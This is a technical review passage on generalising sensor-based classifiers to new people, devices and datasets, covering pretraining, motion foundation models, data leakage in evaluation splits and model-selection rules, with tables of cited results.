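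SimCLR, a contrastive method from image recognition, makes two altered copies of each window, for instance by rotating or rescaling the readings. It trains the network to give the two copies similar features and to give other windows different ones. With s₊ as the similarity between the two copies, s_j as the similarity to another window j, and τ as a constant, the loss is

L = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + Σ_j exp(s_j/τ)) ]

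With τ = 0.2, a similarity of 0.9 between the copies, and three other windows, the loss is 0.05 if each of the other windows has a similarity of 0.1, and 0.74 if each has a similarity of 0.7. In the second case, training pushes the other windows away, which is unhelpful when they are also of people walking. As in augmentation, the alterations must preserve whatever distinguishes the activities.

After either kind of pretraining, the engineer keeps the encoder, the part of the network that turns a window into features, and trains a new classifier on labelled windows. The engineer can freeze the encoder's weights or train them along with the classifier's, which is called fine-tuning.

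### Why sensor datasets are hard to pool

Photographs from different cameras all consist of pixels in three colours, but sensor datasets often lack a common format. Cai and colleagues examined 25 activity datasets for BenchHAR and kept 14, partly because each dataset had to include both accelerometer and gyroscope data. The 14 still covered 13 body positions and 62 activities, and the researchers had to reconcile the datasets' different names for these positions and activities.

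Bräuer, Cauchi and Strodthoff (2026), in *Foundation models for movement data*, ran into the same problem when they compared four published networks. The networks were built for six- or ten-second stretches of data with 20, 30 or 65 readings per second, but the test datasets had 20 to 200 readings per second. One network needed accelerations in m/s² and the others in multiples of gravity. To treat all four alike, the team gave them only accelerometer data, which put two at a disadvantage because they had been trained on data from additional sensors.

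Large health studies often release only a summary of the signal, such as the magnitude of the acceleration. In *Inertia-1* (2026), Xu, Anand and colleagues pretrained networks on each format and found that those given three separate axes consistently outperformed those given only the magnitude. Reducing every dataset to the least detailed format in order to pool them therefore worsens performance.

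Xu and colleagues' networks remained competitive at activity recognition even with a sampling rate of one reading per second. That is too slow to follow individual steps, so the networks probably relied on posture and on how the signal varied over the 30-second windows. Low sampling rates hurt disease prediction more.

Preprocessing can't remove differences in placement, and the biggest collections come almost entirely from the wrist.

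### BenchHAR's results on unseen datasets

BenchHAR combines 14 datasets from 11 countries, with about 258,000 windows, or 430 hours of recordings. Cai and colleagues divided the datasets into five groups. They pretrained an encoder on four groups, froze it, trained a classifier on labelled windows from the same four groups, and tested it on the held-out fifth group.

They tested every combination of eight pretraining methods, three encoders and four classifiers, once with the accelerometer alone and once with the gyroscope added, which gave 192 results. The table gives each method's mean F1 score over its 24 results.

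| Method | Pretraining task | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FOCAL | Contrastive, using the separate sensors | 57.0% |
| SimMTM | Reconstruction and contrastive | 55.5% |
| CRT | Reconstruction in time and frequency | 54.0% |
| CrossHAR | Reconstruction and contrastive | 53.4% |
| BioBankSSL | Recognising how a window has been altered | 52.6% |
| LIMU-BERT | Reconstruction | 52.3% |
| TS2Vec | Contrastive | 48.4% |
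| TS-TCC | Contrastive | 34.8% |

Cai and colleagues conclude that methods combining reconstruction with contrastive learning work best, because these methods have the highest median, 55.0%. But the table gives little reason to choose a method by its type. The best and worst methods are both contrastive and score 22 points apart, while the medians of the four types differ by less than six points. The choice of classifier mattered about as much as the type of method. A small convolutional network averaged 53.7%, compared with 46.3% for a multi-layer perceptron, the simplest of the four classifiers.

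The highest score, 61.31%, came from BioBankSSL with a residual encoder, a convolutional classifier and the accelerometer alone. Luck probably contributed, since this was the best of 192 scores on the test data. The score also varied by more than five points between the five groups.

Cai and colleagues contrast this 61% score with F1 scores above 80% within single datasets, but those come from other studies with different activities and networks. In BenchHAR's own test on new people from familiar datasets, four of the methods averaged 70% with the accelerometer. By that comparison, moving to a new dataset lowers the score by at least nine points, and probably more, because the 70% is an average and the 61% is a maximum.

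The main comparison also doesn't include a network trained from scratch, so it cannot show how much pretraining helped. The better evidence is that scores rose steadily as the researchers added unlabelled windows while keeping the labelled ones fixed.

The extra unlabelled windows helped only if they came from the eight activities the classifier had to recognise. This weakens the practical case for unlabelled data, because somebody has to know what the wearer was doing before they can pick out the useful recordings. But the other activities make up only about a third of BenchHAR, or roughly 140 hours, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with millions of hours of everyday life.

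### Pretraining on the source domains or on outside data

Napoli and Borin compared networks that started from random weights with networks pretrained by two self-supervised methods, TF-C and LFR. TF-C is a contrastive method that matches the features of a window's readings with those of its frequency content. LFR trains the encoder so that its features can predict the outputs of several random networks, which removes the need to choose alterations to the signal. They pretrained with each method on either the source domains or ExtraSensory, an outside collection, and never on the target.

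Pretraining with TF-C on the source domains, followed by ordinary training (ERM) with settings chosen by source validation, significantly raised accuracy on unseen body positions, by 1.9 points on average. Two of the four networks gained 2.9 and 3.9 points. Pretraining gave only limited gains on unseen datasets. The next table covers all the settings tried.

| Method and pretraining data | New dataset: runs better than a random start | Mean difference in points | New position: runs better than a random start | Mean difference in points |
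|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-C, source domains | 48.6% | −0.4 | 64.6% | +1.5 |
| TF-C, ExtraSensory | 42.4% | −1.5 | 57.3% | +0.4 |
| LFR, source domains | 45.8% | −0.4 | 56.2% | +0.1 |
| LFR, ExtraSensory | 49.3% | −0.8 | 56.2% | +0.1 |

Pretraining with TF-C on the source domains improved performance in fewer than half the runs on unseen datasets. Napoli and Borin therefore overstate its benefit for such datasets when they describe it as the only option that consistently improves performance across networks and scenarios.

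Pretraining improved results on new positions without adding any recordings. The encoder learned from the same windows that the classifier later used with labels, so pretraining must have extracted something from them that ERM alone did not. Pretraining on ExtraSensory instead of the source domains gave worse results with TF-C and no better results with LFR. This fits BenchHAR's finding that the content of the extra recordings matters, though ExtraSensory is only one collection.

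### Foundation models for motion

A foundation model is a large pretrained network that engineers adapt to many tasks. Xu and colleagues assembled 18.2 million hours of accelerometer data from more than 115,000 people to study how to build one for motion data. For their main comparison, they pretrained eight methods on wrist recordings from 14,000 participants in NHANES, a US health survey, and tested them on ten separate activity datasets.

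The metric was AUROC, the probability that a window of a given activity gets a higher score for that activity than a window of something else. Guessing gives 50%. The best pretrained network beat the better of two networks trained from scratch by a reported average of 4.0 points.

This figure slightly overstates the benefit of pretraining, because it compares the best of eight pretrained networks with the best of two trained from scratch. The average gain across the ten datasets is 3.7 points, and about half of that comes from OPPORTUNITY, where the score rose from 72.9% to 92.1%. Without OPPORTUNITY, the average gain is 1.9 points. On two of the datasets, a network trained from scratch beat all eight pretrained ones.

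The choice of method again mattered. On HHAR, the phone and watch dataset, the best pretrained network scored 96.8% and the best network trained from scratch scored 89.1%, but one pretrained with SimCLR scored only 68.6%. Enlarging one of the networks from 10 to 100 million weights brought almost no improvement. Xu and colleagues found that adding people and recordings helped, but they tested this on disease prediction, not activity recognition.

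Bräuer and colleagues judged such models less favourably. They fine-tuned four of them, trained four ordinary networks from scratch, and tested them all on people absent from training. The two strongest foundation models, Oxford SSL and ElderNet, each came first or tied for first on four of the six activity datasets. The best ordinary networks did so on three.

A third model, UniMTS, gave the best activity recognition results when its features were frozen but the worst after fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can evidently damage good features in sensor models too, as it did on some of the image benchmarks.

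Foundation models did better when the team repeated the RealWorld test with the sensor at seven body positions, averaging an AUROC of 94.9%, compared with 93.6% for the ordinary networks. The largest lead was at the wrist, where ElderNet scored 96.3% and the best ordinary network 89.8%. ElderNet had learned from wrist data, so this is hardly a test of transfer, but ElderNet also led at the shin, by 98.3% to 97.0%. RealWorld has only 15 participants, and Bräuer and colleagues set aside about a tenth of them, one or two people, for testing. Differences of a point or two could easily change with different test participants.

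In both studies, the networks also learned from labelled recordings from the dataset they were tested on. Xu and colleagues found that wrist pretraining helped with other placements and sensors, but they tested this with classifiers trained on labels from those placements and sensors. The result is useful for a company that can collect some labelled data from its new device, but it does not show how a classifier trained only on wrist recordings would perform on shin recordings.

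The same applies to *Physical activities enable scalable foundation modelling for broad-spectrum health prediction* (2026), which introduces StepFM, a model that predicts health conditions. StepFM learned from wrist accelerometers in the 2011–2014 rounds of NHANES and was then adapted to waist accelerometers from the 2005–2006 round. Its AUROC was 68.4%, compared with 66.4% for its strongest competitor. It also performed best on data from two brands of consumer pedometer. The paper concludes that StepFM has learned rhythms of movement instead of the peculiarities of one device, but a two-point lead after training on the new device is weak evidence for that.

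| Study | Were the test data kept out of pretraining? | Did training use labels from the test dataset? |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Napoli and Borin | Yes | No |
| Xu and colleagues, activities | Yes | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues, diseases | No, the tasks use the pretraining cohorts | Yes |
| Bräuer and colleagues | Yes for three models; the fourth learned from nine public datasets | Yes |
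| StepFM, waist test | Yes, a different survey round | Yes |

Of the studies in the table, only the two without target labels test domain generalisation directly, and their results are more modest. Xu and colleagues' largest gains, which average almost 20 points for disease prediction, come from the tasks whose data overlap most with the pretraining data.

Large pretrained models also exist for other signals. Xu and colleagues mention one trained on more than 10 million electrocardiograms. Diagnosis from electrode signals has little in common with activity recognition, so success there would not show whether pretraining closes the gap for accelerometers.

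### Thousands of people wearing the same wristband

If differences between people are the main obstacle, recording more people should help. Kaifosh and Reardon (2025), in *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction*, tested this with a wristband that reads the electrical activity of muscles. Their team at Meta recorded up to 6,527 people for training, all with the same design of band. They used ordinary training with labels rather than self-supervised pretraining, but no other study here included nearly as many people.

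The problem was severe at first. The team trained a separate gesture classifier for each of 100 people, and for 98% of them, their own classifier worked better than anyone else's. People also did not fall into obvious groups, so one classifier for each of a few types of user would not have been enough.

The team then trained shared networks on more and more people and tested them on others. They fitted the error rate, in per cent, with a curve. For handwriting, in which people write with an imaginary pen, it is

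error = 2.1 + 26.1 N^(−0.36) + 3.6 D^(−4.04)

where N is the number of training participants in hundreds and D is the number of the network's weights in millions. For the largest network the last term is practically zero. The table gives values calculated from the curves for handwriting and for nine finger and thumb gestures, using the largest network for each task.

| Training participants | Handwriting: characters wrong | Training participants | Gestures misclassified |
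|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 45% | 40 | 20% |
| 100 | 28% | 320 | 12% |
| 400 | 18% | 1,280 | 10% |
| 6,527 | 8% | 4,800 | 8% |

Adding participants clearly reduced errors, which were still falling at the largest number tested. But halving the part of the handwriting error that depends on the number of participants takes about seven times as many people. If the curve continued, an error rate of 5% would need roughly 45,000 participants.

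The benefit of recruiting more people depends heavily on the task. In the third task, where the network estimated how fast the wrist was bending, the fitted error fell only from 11.0 to 10.2 degrees per second between 20 and 130 participants. The fitted exponent was 0.04, so even 6,500 participants would bring the error down only to 8.7.

The handwriting result also combines the effects of more data and more varied data. Each person contributed about 75 minutes of data on average, so going from 25 to 6,527 people increased both. Longer recordings of the same 25 people would probably have helped much less, but the curve can't show that.

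Twenty minutes of labelled handwriting from the new user improved median performance by 16%, even for a network trained on 6,400 people. For the network trained on 25 people, those 20 minutes helped as much as 14,000 minutes from about 180 more participants. The people with the highest error rates benefited most. Fine-tuning on one person usually made the network worse for everyone else.

The networks also worked in live use. Twenty people new to the system wrote at a median of 20.9 words per minute, compared with 25.1 for people writing with a finger on an ordinary surface. Some of this success came from the users, who improved with practice and were often coached to write faster and more smoothly.

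For a fixed device, training on data from thousands of people can remove most of the error on new users in at least some tasks. Participants took off the band and moved it slightly between sessions on the same day, so the training data also covered small changes in placement. A different arrangement of electrodes, an old band or a user with a muscle disease would each be a new domain, and the team says it is unclear whether networks trained on able-bodied people will work for patients.

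### Prompting a language model with raw readings

Language models have learned from far more data than any network trained on sensor signals, and their training text includes descriptions of accelerometers and human movement. HARGPT tries to use this knowledge by putting raw sensor readings into a prompt and asking the model to name the activity, without training it on labelled windows.

Lu and colleagues ran HARGPT with GPT-OSS:120b, an open-weight model, on two groups of people from the activity dataset USC-HAD. HARGPT labelled 5.48% and 5.54% of the windows correctly, while a small network trained with ERM reached 67.08% and 64.79%. The comparison favours the small network, which had learned from labelled recordings made with the same sensors.

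The language model's score is also suspiciously low. Random guessing among 12 activities would be right about 8% of the time, and a model that got no information from the signal should do about as well. The prompt or the way the program read the answers may therefore have been at fault. Each window in this dataset contains 1,200 numbers, which are awkward to read as text.

GPT-OSS:120b is also well behind the best models of late 2026, and results from one model with one style of prompt are a poor guide to how other models would do. Lu and colleagues point to SensorLLM, which first trains a language model to connect signals with descriptions in words, and they credit it with strong results across datasets. Their experiment is evidence against pasting raw readings into GPT-OSS:120b, but it doesn't show how well a newer model would do, or one that had first learned to read the signals.

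## How can a test make a classifier look more general than it is?

A test measures generalisation only if nothing about the test recordings has influenced the training. Such influence is called data leakage, and it usually makes the score too high. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in at least 294 papers across 17 scientific fields (cited in Vieira, Bauler et al., *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, 2025).

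Sensor signals are especially prone to leakage because one recording yields many similar windows. A random split puts windows from the same recording in both the training and test sets. Napoli and Borin note that most activity recognition studies use random splits or cross-validation within a single dataset.

### Windows that share readings

UCI-HAR's windows have 128 readings, and each starts 64 readings after the previous one. Let window A cover readings 1 to 128 and window B readings 65 to 192. Both contain readings 65 to 128, which make up half of each window. Even if the signal were pure noise, the averages of A and B would have a correlation of 0.5.

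Suppose a random split puts 80% of the windows in the training set and B in the test set. A and C each have an 80% chance of being in the training set, so there is a 96% chance that at least one is there and a 64% chance that both are. If both are, the network has already trained on every reading in B, half of them in A and half in C, and usually with the same label.

Neighbouring windows of L readings that start s readings apart share a fraction (L − s)/L of their readings. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) calculated this overlap for phones that find their position in a mine from local distortions of the Earth's magnetic field. Some of their windows had 700 readings and started one reading apart, so neighbours shared 99.86% of their readings.

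Across 112 network configurations trained under three kinds of split, the median precision (the share of predictions for a location that are correct, averaged over locations) was 99.2% with a random split, 79.7% on a new phone, and 53.2% on a new person with a new phone. In otherwise identical configurations, raising the step s from 2 to 100 readings lowered random-split precision by a median of 26 percentage points, although the larger step also left fewer windows for training.

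The random split was also a poor guide to which configuration to use. After Platte and colleagues excluded an input that failed under every split, the configurations' ranking in the random split had almost no correlation with their ranking on new phones or new people. For the most informative inputs, adding the phone's orientation raised precision in the random split but lowered it on new phones and people. The way someone held the phone probably helped the network recognise a particular walk through the mine.

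### The same person or machine part on both sides

Leakage can occur even when windows don't overlap. Pebrianto (2026), in *A Group-Aware Comparative Study of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods*, tested one network on two activity datasets, using both a random split and a split that kept all of a person's windows on the same side. The random split raised the F1 score by 3 points on UCI-HAR, whose windows overlap by half, and by 9 points on KU-HAR, whose windows don't overlap. A person's way of moving and the recording conditions are enough to make separate windows alike.

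A random split exaggerates generalisation most when each person has only one label. Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025), in *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, trained networks to recognise Parkinson's disease from scalp recordings (electroencephalography, or EEG). Each of the 81 people supplied about 106 windows, all with the same label, "Parkinson's" or "healthy". When the windows were split randomly into ten parts, the network trained on about 96 windows from the person it was tested on, so it could get the diagnosis right just by recognising the person.

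In another of their tasks, everyone moved or imagined moving their left or right fist. Each person therefore supplied windows of every class, so a classifier could not infer the label by recognising the person. The random split inflated accuracy much less in this task.

A similar effect occurs with heartbeat classifiers. The MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database contains about 110,000 labelled beats from only 47 people. *DeepArrhythmia* (2026) compared a random split of the beats with a standard split that keeps patients separate, using the same type of network. The table gives recall, the share of beats of a given type that the network found, for supraventricular beats, which start above the heart's main pumping chambers, and fusion beats, which combine a normal and an abnormal beat. Both types are abnormal.

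In machine data, the individual part is the equivalent of a person. Vieira and colleagues trained a network to detect bearing faults from vibration, using datasets from Ottawa, Paderborn and Case Western Reserve University (CWRU). They tested it on later segments of the training recordings and on bearings absent from training. They measured AUROC, which is 50% for random guessing.

| Task | Measure | Same people or parts in training and test | New people or parts in test |
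|---|---|---|---|
| Activities, UCI-HAR | F1 | 96.7% | 93.5% |
| Activities, KU-HAR | F1 | 89.4% | 80.1% |
| Parkinson's disease | Balanced accuracy | Almost 100% | 85.4% |
| Alzheimer's, another dementia or healthy | Balanced accuracy | Almost 100% | 58.1% |
| Supraventricular heartbeats | Recall | 90.0% | 9.7% |
| Fusion heartbeats | Recall | 87.5% | 0.5% |
| Bearing faults, Ottawa | AUROC | 99.9% | 87.3% |
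| Bearing faults, Paderborn | AUROC | 98.6% | 54.3% |
| Bearing faults, CWRU | AUROC | 100% | 63.2% |

In most of these comparisons, keeping the people used for training and testing separate also means training on fewer people, which could lower the score even without leakage. Vieira and colleagues ruled this out by keeping the trained network fixed and changing only the test recordings, and they still found gaps of between 13 and 44 points.

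However, the size of the Paderborn gap depends on the method. When the network received a form of the signal that brings out the repeated impacts of a damaged bearing, its AUROC on new bearings was 77%. The original Paderborn study reported 98.3% accuracy with an apparently strict separation of bearings, but Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce that result.

Even leave-one-domain-out testing can leak if the domains share people or parts. Many papers on bearings treat each combination of load and speed as a domain. When the network was tested on bearings it had trained on, but under a new combination of load and speed, it scored 86.9% on Paderborn and 100% on CWRU, far above its scores on new bearings. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025, of which nine split the data by operating condition, eight split it at random and one did not describe its split. All 18 reported results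 above 94%.

### Normalisation and feature selection

If an engineer calculates each channel's mean and standard deviation from all recordings before separating the training and test data, the test recordings influence the numbers on which the network trains. The effect is often small, because every window still goes through the same formula. *How EEG preprocessing shapes decoding performance* (2024) found that keeping the training and test data completely separate during filtering, the removal of eye movements and the handling of bad stretches had no effect on accuracy.

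Normalising each phone's recordings with that phone's own mean and standard deviation has a larger effect, because it also removes the test phone's offset. A new phone has no recordings from which to compute these values, so the test measures domain adaptation rather than domain generalisation.

Using the test labels to choose features is worse. With 20 recordings, half from each of two classes, and 1,000 yes-or-no features of pure noise, about 21 features will match at least 15 of the 20 labels by luck. If an engineer picks those 21 before cross-validating, the classifier will appear to work. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) therefore recommends repeating the selection within each training fold.

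### The wind-tunnel gas study

Researchers can avoid all of these leaks by handling the data differently. The problem is harder to fix when they recorded one class at a time.

In 2013, Vergara and colleagues published recordings of ten gases in a wind tunnel. This collection is separate from their Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset. They made 18,000 recordings over 16 months with 72 metal-oxide sensors. Each trial lasted 260 seconds, with gas flowing from second 20 to second 200, and a fan cleared the tunnel for two minutes before and after. At least 17 publications used the collection to test gas classifiers.

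Dennler and colleagues worked out the order of the trials from the times in the file names. They found that Vergara and colleagues had recorded the gases in separate batches, often weeks apart, and had never alternated gases between trials. The original description mentioned a random order, which readers could take to include the choice of gas.

Dennler and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on a tenth of a second of data from each of a random 80% of the trials and tested it on the rest. When they used the first tenth of a second, the classifier identified the gas with 94.3% accuracy, although no gas entered the tunnel until 20 seconds later.

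This was possible because the sensors' resting values had drifted between batches. Suppose a sensor has a resting resistance of 50 kilohms in March, when the team records methanol, and 60 kilohms in June, when it records ammonia. A threshold of 55 kilohms then separates "methanol" trials from "ammonia" trials even in clean air. A random split puts trials from both months in both the training and test sets, so the threshold works just as well on the test data.

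With a randomised order, the team would have recorded both gases in both months. A resting value of 50 would still indicate March, but either gas would be equally likely:

P(gas | resting value) = P(gas)

If researchers randomised the order of the recordings, a classifier could do no better than guess before the gas arrived. The sensors would still drift, so researchers would still need to test the classifier on later recordings to find out how accurate it remains.

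Subtracting the signal in each trial's first tenth of a second helped only partly, because the drift within trials also varied from batch to batch. Accuracy started at chance, was clearly above it by second 5, and reached about 80% by second 35. It then jumped to nearly 100% at second 40, probably when the gas had reached the sensors.

To reduce the effect of drift further, Dennler and colleagues kept only methanol, ethylene and butanol, which Vergara and colleagues had recorded close together in time. They also used a group of sensors with less drift and left out the sensor that drifted most. Without baseline correction, accuracy was already about 75% before the gas release and barely rose afterwards. With the correction, it stayed slightly above chance (33.3%) until the release and then rose slowly to just over 60%.

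That 60% is a far more believable measure of gas recognition than the near-perfect scores on the full collection, even though three gases should be easier to distinguish than ten. It may underestimate the sensors' ability, because this group was slightly to one side of the gas stream.

Dennler and colleagues recommend measuring a reference gas at short intervals and presenting the gases in random order. Where random order isn't practical, researchers can record each gas in several batches and use different batches for training and testing.

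### Test data in pretraining collections

Large sensor collections used for pretraining may already contain the test data, as may the web images used to train CLIP. *IMU-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for wrist sensors, excludes WISDM, PAMAP2 and five other public datasets from its tests because commonly used training collections include them. For a model pretrained on those collections, these datasets are not unseen domains, even if the pretraining used no labels.

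Splitting training and test data by participant identifier can also fail. *IMU-Bench* found a public dataset in which a copy of training participant 46's data appeared in the test set as participant 48. Every network its team trained was most accurate on this participant, at 88% to 100%, compared with 38% to 88% for the other five. With six test participants, a duplicate that scores 30 points too high raises the average by 5 points.

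### Checks on a published result

The wind-tunnel check works for many other signals. If a classifier is trained and tested on a stretch of signal that should contain no information about the label, any accuracy above chance points to a leak or a flaw in the experiment. *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026) applied this check to the two seconds before people began to imagine speaking. Some prompts were words and others were single speech sounds, a difference that was easy to detect. Restricting the test to the speech sounds roughly halved the effect found in those two seconds and eliminated an apparent gain of 2.9 points over chance during the imagined speech.

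The check works only if the stretch is uninformative. The seconds before someone starts walking are a bad choice, because the person has often just stood up. The check also doesn't work for a diagnosis, because a patient has the disease throughout the recording. In that case, the test has to use new people.

Another check is to replace the signal with one that cannot contain the answer. *CoupleFlow* (Alavi and Williamson, 2026) did this for classifiers that use brain signals to determine which of several talkers a person is listening to. It substituted the same listener's recording from another trial, or shifted the recording by at least two seconds so that it no longer matched the speech. If a classifier relies on the brain's response to the speech, its accuracy should fall to chance in both cases. According to the paper, earlier classifiers had reported accuracies of 95% to 97% from one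 second of data, but their accuracy dropped to near chance when the training and test data came from different trials.

The pattern of errors can also reveal a leak. In a dataset where people wrote one letter repeatedly before moving on to the next, *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found that the network often confused neighbours in the alphabet, such as f and g. Those letters don't look especially alike, but they were recorded close together if people wrote the letters in alphabetical order. *CrossPT-EEG* (2024) found that accuracy was highest on the first few test images after the training images, which suggests that the network was partly recognising when the signal was recorded.

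Readers without access to the data can identify what will be new when the classifier is used, such as the person, the device or the bearing, and check whether the researchers kept the test examples of it out of training. One sentence in the paper is sometimes enough to tell. *ECG-LDC* (2026) states that it split the MIT-BIH database at random, 70% for training and 30% for testing, so its results give little evidence of how the classifier would perform on new patients.

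If a dataset has no patient identifiers, researchers can at least search for near-identical recordings across the split, as *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026) did with recordings used to detect a heart condition. This search can miss two recordings of the same patient made years apart.

A score from a random split isn't necessarily badly inflated. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026) compared random splits with splits into consecutive blocks on 23 tasks using light-based recordings of brain activity. Average accuracy was 59.9% with random splits and 58.6% with consecutive blocks, and two tasks accounted for most of the difference. In those two, the proportions of the classes differed between sessions, so even the consecutive blocks could not fully separate the effect of the class from that of the session.

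## How can a model be chosen when the target domain cannot be seen?

Training usually produces more than one classifier, because engineers try several learning rates, penalty weights and random seeds, and save the network at intervals. Napoli and Borin measured each network every 100 steps over 10,000 steps, so a single run gave them 100 versions, or checkpoints, to choose from. Engineers would ordinarily compare these versions on data from the place where the classifier will work, but in domain generalisation they have no such data.

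Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing a model is itself a learning problem, at least as hard as fitting the network. They therefore regard a training method as incomplete until its designers state how to choose its settings. A claim about VREx, for example, means little without a rule for setting its penalty weight.

### Three selection rules

DomainBed includes three rules for choosing a model. In pooled source validation, the engineer sets aside part of each source domain, pools these parts and picks the candidate with the highest accuracy on them. In leave-one-domain-out validation, the engineer leaves out each source domain in turn, trains a network on the others and tests it on the domain left out. The engineer repeats this for each setting, then trains a final network on all the source domains using the setting with the highest average accuracy. In oracle selection, the engineer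 picks the candidate with the highest accuracy on labelled target data.

The table shows how much computation it takes to try 20 settings with four source domains. HHAR, the phone and watch dataset, has four source domains when one of its five devices is the target.

| Rule | Assumption | Networks to train |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled source validation | The target resembles the mixture of sources | 20 |
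| Leave-one-domain-out validation | The target differs from the sources much as they differ from one another | 80, plus the final one |
| Oracle selection | Labelled target data are available | 20 |

Pooled validation has some support from theory, which bounds the target error by the source error plus a term for the distance between the domains. When that distance is large, the bound is too loose to be much use. With sensor signals, the validation data must also come from people who are not in the training data, or the rule will favour networks that recognise the wearer. Napoli and Borin split every source domain by person for this reason.

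Leave-one-domain-out validation resembles the real problem more closely, but its trial networks train on one domain fewer than the final network. PCL, the imagined-movement dataset, has only three domains. With one held out as the target and another for validation, each trial network would train on a single domain, and the best settings for that may not be the best for the final network, which trains on two.

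Oracle selection is impossible in real use, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask researchers to label oracle results clearly and to limit access to the target. They allowed 20 evaluations on the target, one per setting, each at the end of training. They selected models on a fifth of the target data and measured accuracy on the rest. With these limits, an oracle score can be too low as well as too high. The table shows ERM's average accuracy under each selection rule.

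| Rule | All seven image datasets | Without the coloured digits |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled source validation | 67.0% | 69.5% |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 63.8% | 68.7% |
| Oracle selection | 68.9% | 70.7% |

Leave-one-domain-out validation takes more computation than pooled validation but scored lower. Most of the gap comes from one artificial dataset, though the method also did slightly worse on the other six. The oracle's advantage on those six comes mainly from Terra Incognita, a dataset of wildlife camera images, where it raised accuracy from 47.2% to 52.7%. On Office-Home, the oracle scored 0.4 points below pooled validation.

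### A task on which both source-based rules fail

In Spurious-Fourier, the artificial signal task from WOODS, the clue that is more accurate in training fails in the target domain. The low frequency agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two source domains but only 10% in the target, while the high frequency agrees 75% of the time in all three.

Suppose one candidate network relies on the low frequency and another on the high one. The low-frequency network scores (80 + 90)/2 = 85% in pooled validation if the sources are equally large. In leave-one-domain-out validation, a network that learns the low frequency from the first source scores 90% on the second, and one that learns it from the second scores 80% on the first, so the average is again 85%.

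| Measure | Low frequency | High frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled source validation | 85% | 75% |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 85% | 75% |
| Worst source domain | 80% | 75% |
| Target domain | 10% | 75% |

Both rules select the low frequency by ten points, and judging by the worst source would lead to the same choice. A rule could instead subtract a multiple of the standard deviation between the sources, which is five points for the low frequency and zero for the high one. It would select the high frequency only if the multiple exceeded two, and the source data give no reason to choose a multiple that large.

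Source validation can also make a working method fail by selecting the wrong setting. In the earlier VREx example, the unstable clue has error rates of 10% and 20% in the two source domains, and the stable clue has an error rate of 25% in both. VREx switches to the stable clue when the penalty weight exceeds 40. An engineer who tries weights of 10 and 100 gets source accuracies of 85% and 75%, so source validation selects the weight of 10, at which the penalty is too weak to make VREx switch.

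The results match this arithmetic. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues trained networks with nine methods, and under source validation every method scored between 9.2% and 10.4% on the target. Under oracle selection, VREx reached 63.7% and IRM 58.8%, while ERM reached 12.1% and none of the other methods exceeded 21.5%. VREx and IRM had evidently produced networks that used the high frequency, but source validation did not select them. For most of the other methods, a better selection rule would have gained little. The team did not report leave-one-domain-out validation on this task, so the arithmetic is the only evidence that it fails here.

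Oracle selection can also favour a network that has learned almost nothing. In the two WOODS video tasks, networks that rely on colour do far worse than guessing, so a network that has hardly learned the task can outscore them. The best oracle scores on these tasks were barely above guessing and may come from such networks.

DomainBed's coloured digits show the same dependence on the selection rule. Averaged over the three possible targets, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0% under source validation, but 70.2% and 58.5% under oracle selection. Ye and colleagues, who note that researchers have not agreed on a rule, chose their models for the coloured digits by accuracy on the target, so practitioners cannot count on the large lead that VREx had over ERM in that experiment.

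Leave-one-domain-out validation can also favour a network that learns nothing when one of the sources is reversed. Suppose a two-class task has two sources, and the clue agrees with the label 90% of the time in one and 10% in the other. A network that learns to use the clue in one source scores 10% on the other, because the relationship is reversed there. A setting with which the network learns nothing scores 50%, so validation selects it. This probably explains why ERM's average on the coloured digits fell from 52.0% to 34.2% under this method. If accuracy on the reversed target stayed at about 10%, the other two targets must have averaged about 46%, which is close to guessing.

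### The cost on real sensors

Real recordings are less adversarial, and the measured gaps between source validation and oracle selection are smaller. For the real datasets in WOODS, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best source validation score from each of 20 settings and applied oracle selection only to those checkpoints. Switching from source validation to this oracle selection raised ERM's average on the four sensor datasets from 69.7% to 70.8%, and its result on HHAR from 84.4% to 85.3%.

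Even with oracle selection, IRM and VREx averaged 68.2% and 63.2% on these datasets, below ERM without the oracle. Poor selection among the settings tried therefore can't be the main reason for their weak results on real signals, although a wider search might have included better settings.

In HAROOD, the activity-recognition benchmark, Lu and colleagues found that oracle selection beat source validation by nearly two points. Part of the difference is luck, because they selected the oracle's models on the same target data they used to measure accuracy, whereas DomainBed sets aside a separate portion for selection. The methods' ranking stayed largely the same. With the convolutional network, ERM++ came first under both selection rules and ERM moved from 11th to 8th. A benchmark can thus compare methods reasonably well under source validation, even if each could have scored higher.

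Napoli and Borin examined the choice of checkpoint within a run. They changed one, two or all three of the initialisation, the architecture and the training objective, and took the ten best combinations for each network. The table shows the average gain over plain ERM, in points, first with the checkpoint selected by source validation and then with the checkpoint that performed best on the target.

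| Components changed | New dataset: source validation | New dataset: oracle | New position: source validation | New position: oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | +0.8 | +1.4 | +1.4 | +3.4 |
| Two | +2.5 | +3.5 | +2.1 | +6.5 |
| Three | +2.3 | +4.3 | +2.0 | +7.6 |

With all three components changed, source validation recovered about 53% of the oracle gain on new datasets and 26% on new body positions. The paper's abstract reports these figures, which come from the least favourable row. With two changed, the shares were 72% and 33%. The most striking case was the residual network with all three changed, which did 1.0 point worse than plain ERM on new datasets under source validation but 2.8 points better with the oracle's checkpoints.

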